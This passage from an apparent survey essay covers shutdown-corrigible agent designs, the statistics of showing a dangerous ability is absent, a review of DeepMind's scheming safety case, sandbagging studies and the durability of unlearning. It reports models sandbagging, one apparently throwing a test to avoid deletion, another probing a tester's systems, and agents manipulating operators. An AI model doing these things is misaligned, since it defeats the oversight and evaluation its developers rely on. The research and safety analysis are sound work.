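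Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with this by making the agent plan for both possibilities. The agent imagines one world in which someone sets the button to "continue" and another in which someone sets it to "stop", and it cannot affect how much weight each world gets. It then maximises

E[ task reward, if the button is set to "continue" ] + E[ shutdown reward, if the button is set to "stop" ]

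The shutdown reward is 0 if everything shuts down properly and −k if it does not. If k is 50, the obedient helper is worth 9 + 0 = 9, while the disobedient one is worth 10 − 50 = −40. The agent now builds the obedient helper, even though doing so lowers its other reward from 10 to 9. Carey and Everitt proved that with a large enough k, causal indifference produces an agent that obeys the button, provided that obedience is possible and the agent has no incentive to mislead its operators.

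However, this protection depends on what the designer counts as shutting down. In Carey and Everitt's model, an agent has shut down only if its subagents have too, so they assume an answer to the question that Armstrong thought was hard. They say that the definition of shutdown has received little attention, and that shutdown is hard to define for a system that has given its work to other agents. Ideally, they think, shutdown would end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

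Causal indifference also does not stop an agent from manipulating its operators. In one of their examples, a person is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and asks for it exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation earns the agent extra reward, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction follows. The person's expected value is then −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down at the start would have given 0.

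An agent could also make itself hard to switch off by making people depend on it, without interfering with the button. Carey and Everitt therefore require that shutting the agent down never leave people worse off, on average, than some neutral level. This is another upper limit, on how indispensable the agent can become. They propose an algorithm that enforces this limit and also ensures that the agent obeys and the operator is properly informed. But to apply the algorithm directly, the designer would need to know the person's true values, and a designer who knew them could have the agent pursue them, which would leave little need for a shutdown button.

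Holtman, unlike Soares and colleagues, reported a design that meets all five requirements, including the one on successors. His safety layer calculates the necessary compensation when someone presses the shutdown button. He proved that the layer works in a large class of worlds, as long as nothing there is hostile enough to break it. He also didn't have to define a subagent, because his model treats everything, including people and machines, as part of one physical process, and treats orders to a subagent as ordinary actions.

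Carey and Everitt nevertheless wrote in 2023 that no algorithm yet satisfied all of Soares's criteria. Part of the disagreement is about which criteria to use, because they meant a broader, informal list that also includes avoiding manipulation and repairing broken safety equipment. Holtman himself later described an agent that met every formal requirement but was less corrigible than people would want.

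### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Thornley and colleagues try to avoid the two-sided result of Thornley's theorem by designing an agent that prefers one history to another only if both last equally long. The agent would rather collect three coins than two in five steps, but it has no preference between a history of five steps and one of ten. If it gains nothing from a longer or shorter history, it has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone from pressing it.

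Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small gridworlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available history lengths. An agent that always picks the longer of two histories scores 0, and one that picks each half the time scores 1, the maximum. They measured usefulness by how many coins an agent collected compared with the most it could have collected in a history of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

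Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness does not count a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short history and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 100. A neutral agent delays it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, but it still receives the highest usefulness score because it collects as many coins as it can in each length of history. The loss grows without bound as the long history becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They remove the agent's reason to exceed the upper limit by weakening its reason to meet the lower one.

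Whether a neutral agent would build subagents that resist shutdown depends on when a history ends. If it ends when the original agent stops, the agent has no preference about what its subagents do afterwards. Like an agent with compensation, it would build a subagent that ignores the button if doing so took slightly fewer resources. If a history ends only when every subagent has stopped too, the agent is also neutral about how long they run and has no reason to make them resist shutdown. But for this, the designer must again define what counts as a subagent.

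### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes the strongest claim about successors. He first proves that no single reward function can satisfy all of the Soares criteria in every world where the agent can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophes earn it reward. He therefore gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: defer to the human, preserve access to the switch, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the task. The fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation.

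Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the lower objectives cannot outweigh deference. For example, if the scores for the task run from −1 to 1, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An assistant scores +7 for waiting for approval. If everything else goes as badly as possible, its total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without approval, it scores −7, and its total is at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is always better. Switching itself off unasked also scores −7, so the design protects equally against both failures at the button.

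Nayebi extends the result to agents that work over many rounds and launch other agents, including copies of themselves. Even if the agent makes errors in learning each objective and in planning, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible stays below a bound that depends on the size of those errors.

The claim about successors assumes that launching a new agent is a recognised action and that every agent launched this way inherits the five objectives word for word. The theorem therefore assumes that successors will obey, and does not show that the agent would choose to build obedient ones. These are strong assumptions. They may be reasonable for software that can start new processes only through a controlled command, but they would not cover Armstrong's robot, which assembles its subagent out of spare parts.

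The bound is also weak over long periods. It includes, as a factor, the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds, where γ is the discount factor. The proof also requires the gaps between the weights to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi calculates that a designer can achieve this by adjusting the weights alone only if γ is below about 1/3, and must otherwise cap the rewards. With γ at 0.3, a reward three steps away is worth less than 3% of its original value. The sum over ten rounds is then about 72,600, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

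The inheritance rule fails if somebody changes an agent's objectives after launch. Nayebi proves that no general method can check whether the modified agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For any program, one can describe an agent that runs it and takes a catastrophic action if and only if the program finishes. A method that could always tell which of these agents are safe would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

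This result applies equally to lower and upper limits. The same proof works if the agent switches itself off when the program finishes, so checking whether an arbitrary agent will ever shut itself down is also impossible. The result rules out only a method that works for every possible agent, so a designer may still be able to prove that a particular design is safe. Nayebi shows that a check covering a fixed number of steps can be done in a reasonable amount of time, even for an arbitrary agent, but an agent that passes may still disobey after those steps.

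## Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

To keep a model under a capability cap, a developer must be able to tell whether the model is under it. A model that breaks into a test computer once has the ability to do so, but if it fails, the tester learns only that it failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one amount of training. The ability is absent only if the model would also fail with every other prompt, set of tools and training method, and nobody can try them all. Attainable value is the maximum over all policies, and a test tries only a few of them, so a fair test can underestimate it but not overestimate it.

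AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has caught models cheating on tests of ability. In one hacking test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. Testers therefore have to check whether a model passed fairly. They can do that by reading the record of one attempt, but no single record can show that an ability is absent.

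### The case against upper bounds, and a narrower claim

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. Testers rely on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, and they have no principled way to know when they have succeeded.

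Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The model is now old, but the low first score was due to the testers' mistake, and a cap based on it would have been badly wrong. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still learn the missing skills from material in its prompt.

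Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defends a narrower kind of upper bound, one on a specific measure of harm in a specific deployment, such as the number of backdoors a model hides in a company's code each month. To find it, the developer replaces everyone it distrusts with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors has more people, and probably more skill, than all the lone terrorists likely to use the model. If the team can't do serious harm with it, the terrorists probably can't either. To stand in for a model that might misbehave, the developer builds a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could.

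This method works only while the deployment stays the same, so the developer has to repeat the tests as tools and training methods improve. The model also has to stay on the developer's own servers. Redwood Research concedes that no team can match what the whole machine learning community could do with unlimited time once a model's weights were public.

The two positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess how people might misuse an existing model, if they are better than the attackers at finding its abilities. They are much more pessimistic about assessing a model that acts on its own, because the testers would then have to be better than the model itself at finding its abilities.

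Redwood Research proposes training such models on the dangerous task, since rewarding success should remove a habit of holding back. But this training usually needs people who can demonstrate success or at least recognise it, and they may be unable to do either for abilities beyond their own. A model might also hold back very selectively. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the problem. A bounded claim is therefore best supported when the model is less capable than the people testing it.

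### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 for p = 0.01. A model with a success rate of 1% or more would succeed at least once in over 95% of such tests, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

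| True success rate | Chance that 300 trials all fail | Failures in a row needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 0% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

A model may still have an ability if its success rate is below 1%. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would probably pass the 300-trial test, but somebody who then tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also holds only for the prompts, tools and training used in the test. More trials of GPT-4 Turbo with the original software would only have measured the misleading 5% more precisely.

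Published results often lack the details that this calculation needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several developers' reports of zero or near-zero success. It found that OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic and Google counted tasks. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each task, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 depending on difficulty. A score of 0% therefore means something different in each case, and it puts no upper limit on the true success rate unless the developer also reports the number of trials.

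Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) examine what such tests can establish. The first, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats absence as a claim that needs its own evidence. The tester chooses a threshold success rate in advance, and concludes that the model's true rate is lower only if a model at the threshold would rarely have done so badly. Testers can also check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

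Testing many abilities at once requires more trials for each one, because every test adds another chance of wrongly declaring an ability absent. With ten abilities and a total error rate of 5%, the simplest correction allows 0.5% for each, which raises the number of consecutive failures required from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing abilities had used too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

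Better attacks can provide stronger evidence than extra trials. Kaur calculates how far a test with no successes should shift the odds between two possible success rates. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, failure on all 520 prompts of a benchmark shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3. Suppose a skilled team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failure by that team shifts the odds towards the model being safe by a factor of 9. For the lower pair of rates, it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts, all failing, to shift the odds by the same factor. The team's figures are hypothetical, and a real team could estimate its own only by practising on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

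The same arithmetic applies to a lower limit on reliability. One success proves that a robot can reach its charger, but it takes 299 successes without a failure to show that it does so at least 99% of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completed a task properly in 27 of 32 runs and did irreversible damage in the other five. At that rate, an auditor who watched one run would miss the problem 84% of the time.

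### When a finite test is enough

In the second ICML paper, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a much larger set of tasks. They find that the answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

Random sampling can estimate an average however the model works, so the calculation for 300 trials needed no assumption about the model's internals. A developer who wants a separate average for each of many settings may need samples in proportion to the number of settings. If the settings overlap enough, one shared set of samples is enough for all of them.

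Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for claims about every case. It concerns programs that small logic circuits can compute, and the proof compares two of them. The first never gives a bad answer, while the second gives bad answers on one unbroken run of inputs at a random position. Suppose there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, each 40 bits long, and the run contains 2,001 of them. A tester who tries 137 million inputs has only about a 25% chance of hitting the run, and if they all miss, the tester can't tell the two programs apart.

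Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is the same until a test lands in the run. Knowing that the program is small doesn't help either, since even a small circuit can check whether an input lies between two numbers. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks but have not proved this.

The result changes if the tester knows enough about the program's structure. Suppose the tester knows that the program computes a parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s among some chosen bits of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random test has an even chance of exposing a program that computes the wrong one. After 20 tests, the chance of missing the error is about one in a million. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for predicting a language model's answers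 to untested prompts from its answers to tested ones.

This impossibility result applies to both lower and upper limits. Wu and colleagues count wrong answers, so their proof shows that the tester cannot certify that a program does arithmetic correctly on every input, which is a lower limit. If dangerous answers are counted instead, the same proof shows that the tester cannot certify an upper limit. A lower limit is easier to confirm only when it requires an ability to appear on at least one input, because an upper limit always requires the ability to appear on none.

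### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers have nevertheless relied on claims that a system lacks an ability. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An inability case argues that the system isn't capable of causing one. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop the system, that it would not choose to cause a catastrophe, or that another trusted AI has judged it safe. Schulz considered inability the easiest of these to argue, but expected that developers would soon be unable to argue it as models improved.

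In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability case. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used internally, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, so lacking either would be enough to rule out such harm. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both because the model did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

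*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) critiques DeepMind's safety case in detail. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence, then look for reasons to doubt each step. After reading the case separately, they built their own model of the system, traced ways it could cause harm and developed three counter-arguments. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural bias towards showing that it was safe.

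The reviewers first challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases ordinary checks let a bad change through without anyone having to hide it. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to DeepMind's statement that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. Both cases are weaker evidence about scheming, since they were accidents. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

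The tests were also less varied than their number suggests. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave the argument real support, one on covering up tracks and one on getting forbidden content past a monitor. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the particular skills tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use.

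The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had mostly tested the model alone. They described the language model as one of eleven parts in the deployed system, which also included memory, tools and the software that assembles prompts. Memory could gradually supply facts about the system's situation that the model would not have worked out in a single session. The software that directs the model could combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence. As with Armstrong's robot and its subagent, measuring one part can underestimate what the parts can do together.

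The reviewers also doubted that behavioural tests could ever be enough for such serious risks. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion, and ruling out a higher probability by testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. The reviewers wanted other kinds of evidence, including evidence about how the developer builds and oversees its systems.

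This shows only that the tests did not rule out successful scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model could have managed it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in a deployment decision or had meant it as research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment. But one of their objections, that the model might have done badly on purpose, would apply to research too, and DeepMind had raised it itself.

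### When a model holds back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test or task. Because a model may be sandbagging, a low score cannot confirm that it has fallen below a lower limit on an ability or stayed within an upper one. Suppose a company requires its model to stay good at finding security flaws in code, and the model scores below the required level. The model may have lost the ability, or it may be holding back. A good score would show that it still has the ability, but the company can get one only if the model tries.

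The security example is realistic. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report flaws that a weaker overseer would also find and to withhold harder ones, even when questioned repeatedly. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is harder to detect than some other misbehaviour because it is defined relative to the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

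*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. After 160 hours of work, without being allowed to train the models, it classified one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

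Removing sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify the sandbaggers. That matters less to a developer checking an upper limit, who needs to know what the model can do and not why it did badly before. However, training on one kind of task did not reliably restore performance on another, so the developer needs a correct example from the same test.

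Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that hold back for reasons of their own. Their study was also small, with ten models across a trial game and the final one. Monitoring a model's internal activity worked better than reading its answers, but the harmless quirks misled the detectors. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that such detectors also work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

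There is less evidence that models sandbag without being trained or told to. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of an AISI report by the law firm CMS, says that models could sometimes sandbag when asked but that AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a case close to spontaneous sandbagging, in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

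Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which selective sandbagging requires. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These audits examined behaviour, not ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed what the model did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. A low score from a recent model may therefore be weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older one.

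### Two limits in computer science

Computer scientists also study upper limits on what any method can do, and one proposed limit was refuted in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions on three variables each. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, but nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it, and many other results depended on it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found such an algorithm, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The earlier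 failures to find a fast enough algorithm had been evidence about the methods people had tried.

In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a limit on matrix multiplication, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A faster method, which outside researchers have re-proved, multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n²·²⁵ arithmetic operations. The November paper adds the proof that no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The proof covers even algorithms that nobody has thought of, because the problem is defined by exact rules for what the input is, what counts as a correct answer and which operations an algorithm may use. Nobody has an equally exact description of every prompt, tool and training method that people might try on a language model.

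## Whether a capability cap lasts

To last, a cap on a dangerous ability has to withstand both deliberate attack and ordinary progress. An attacker may train the ability into a model that lacks it, or the developer's next model may pick it up along with everything else it learns.

Researchers have studied deliberate attacks on capability caps by removing knowledge from language models and then trying to restore it. In each experiment, the same model has to keep its general skills (a lower limit) and lose one particular skill (an upper limit), so the two kinds of limit can be compared unusually directly.

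### Unlearning

During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This process adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts.

Unlearning changes a model after pretraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the parameters to increase the loss on dangerous text. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity when it processes such text and are meant to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

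Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the dangerous skill with WMDP, which consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their own method, LOCUS, finds the parts of the model that contribute most to the dangerous answers and changes them mainly in directions that matter little for general skills. They then trained each model on biology again to see how fast its score recovered. The original model scored 64.8%, and guessing would score 25%.

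| Method | General skill kept | Biology score after unlearning | After 25 steps of retraining | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 87.4% | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Scrambling internal activity | 94.0% | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 95.8% | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

After gradient ascent, 25 steps of retraining restored 85% of the lost points. After LOCUS, 25 steps restored a quarter of them, and 100 steps restored three quarters. Das and Roy claim only that their method delays recovery.

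The lower limit also reduced the model's general skill, by an eighth with gradient ascent and by about 4% even with LOCUS. The two kinds of skill partly share the same internal patterns. Das and Roy measured the overlap at between 0.19 and 0.32, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments on models with up to 1 billion parameters. They enforced the lower limit by discarding any run that damaged general skill too much, for instance by more than one percentage point on a broad knowledge test. The upper limit was harder to judge because they first had to try to restore the targeted skill with a second round of training. Almost every method suppressed that skill at first, but retraining typically restored it immediately.

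Their own method, MUDMAN, changes a parameter only when the change would both harm the unwanted skill and help general skill. They calculate these changes on a copy of the model that they keep retraining in the unwanted skill, so that they can find and damage what an attacker would revive. By their measure, MUDMAN beat the previous best method by 40%.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, investigated why lost skills return so quickly. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical output, even on Korean text. When they taught both models Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster because its parameters still contained knowledge of Korean that its output no longer showed.

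A third model started from random parameters and learned to imitate the output of the same English-only model, a process called distillation. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Lee and colleagues used distillation to make unlearning last. They suppressed a skill in one model and then distilled that model into a new one, which copied its behaviour without inheriting its parameters.

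The result depends on how well the first step met both limits. In an arithmetic experiment, the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The best unlearning method left 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to lose. A weaker method left 62% and 6.8%, and distilling the model it produced gave less protection.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

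damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the model doesn't change, and when α and β are both 1, it starts from scratch. In between, more protection takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining on these simple language and arithmetic tasks as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

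### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters that were meant to learn biology but not medicine. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

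The usual approach is to drop whole documents from the training data. Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier to pick out individual medical tokens, which they either replaced with a blank marker or left visible without training the model to predict them. They filtered tokens because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

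Their largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

Token filtering also made the model easier to control in one respect. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more harmless requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

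Filtered models got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. Retraining closed it. At the largest size, an unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as much medical text as the model trained with blanked-out tokens to return to the ordinary level. The unlearned model had started out much worse at medical text, so its low initial score made it look safer than it was.

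Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added suppression to filtering. They removed documents containing the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers to test questions, and the last shows how much medical text brought it back to the unfiltered model's level on such text:

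| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

The attack took 20 times longer against suppression than against filtering alone, and suppression harmed the model's performance in biology less than token filtering did. Unlearning again produced the worst medical score before the attack, and the attack quickly overcame it.

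Token filtering has a much smaller advantage over unlearning here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model whose training data they had already filtered. The benefit of suppression also depends on the measure. When tested on medical questions rather than medical text, the suppressed model matched the token-filtered one after the longest attack.

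The model was pretrained on some 20 billion tokens, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.09 million tokens an attacker needed to undo the strongest protection were only 0.01% of that amount. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the attack took 0.39 million tokens, or 0.017% of the pretraining text. As the models grew, the attack needed more text, but less in proportion to the amount used in pretraining.

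### Why the kept skills last

In these experiments, the lower limit mostly held and retraining broke the upper limit. But the researchers tried to break only the upper limit, by restoring the removed skill. They had measured general skills beforehand but did not try to destroy them.

Unlearning shows that destroying a skill is not hard. Das and Roy needed only 33 minutes on a single chip to cut Qwen3-8B's scores on dangerous capabilities, and someone who wanted to ruin its general skills could probably do so at least as quickly. Nothing about the parameters themselves makes a lower limit on capability easier to maintain than an upper one.

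Copying makes an upper limit on a model's capability harder to maintain than a lower limit. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, an upper limit has to hold in every copy, because anyone who restores a dangerous skill can share the result. A lower limit that requires the skill to exist somewhere needs only one good copy, so it still holds if someone ruins theirs.

A lower limit that applies to every copy of a model is as fragile as an upper limit, and for the same reason. A developer might want every copy to keep its ability to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can train that ability away. If the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain the model freely, so both limits are easier to defend.

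### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November, and it cannot recall a copy once somebody has downloaded it.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot saw its models get better at hacking as it expanded the later stages of training, although it had not set out to teach hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

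Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A model passed a task if it used the flaw to run code of its own choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
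| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still gained 48 points on its predecessor, about a sixth less than the 57 points it would have gained without the removal.

The low starting point does not seem to be specific to Moonshot's test. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports on British and American government testing in July, includes a different test of building attacks from known flaws. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

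General progress probably closed much of the gap that the removal had left, since K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning than K3, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. However, some of the gain may have come from security material that the removal missed, and Moonshot's figures are not enough to separate the two effects. K3.1 Pro also builds on the same base model as K3, so the removal could not affect what that base model had already learned.

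The results may differ from those of the medical experiments partly because of the subject. Medicine depends heavily on facts, and a model that never reads them can do little in the field. Attacking software uses many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. The released model scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The medical experiments also used models more than a thousand times smaller, so they are weak evidence about what filtering would do at this scale.

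A user could recover some of the lost capability without retraining the model by attempting each task more times. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unrestricted version solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from extra attempts would be smaller.

Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, rather than to hold its model to a fixed level of ability. It also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal made a difference relative to freely available models, because the unrestricted version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. But a cap set by reference to other companies' models rises whenever those models improve. The reference level under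 the stepwise baseline similarly drifts upwards as the agent gains power.

### Caps on spending and computation

A regulator who cannot reliably measure or remove an ability might limit what goes into it, such as money or computation. These are easier to count, but the ability that a given amount produces changes over time.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a fixed spending cap will, after two years, allow a level of ability that would have cost 169 times the cap when it was set. To keep the permitted level constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap by about 92% every year. A cap of $1 million would fall to about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two.

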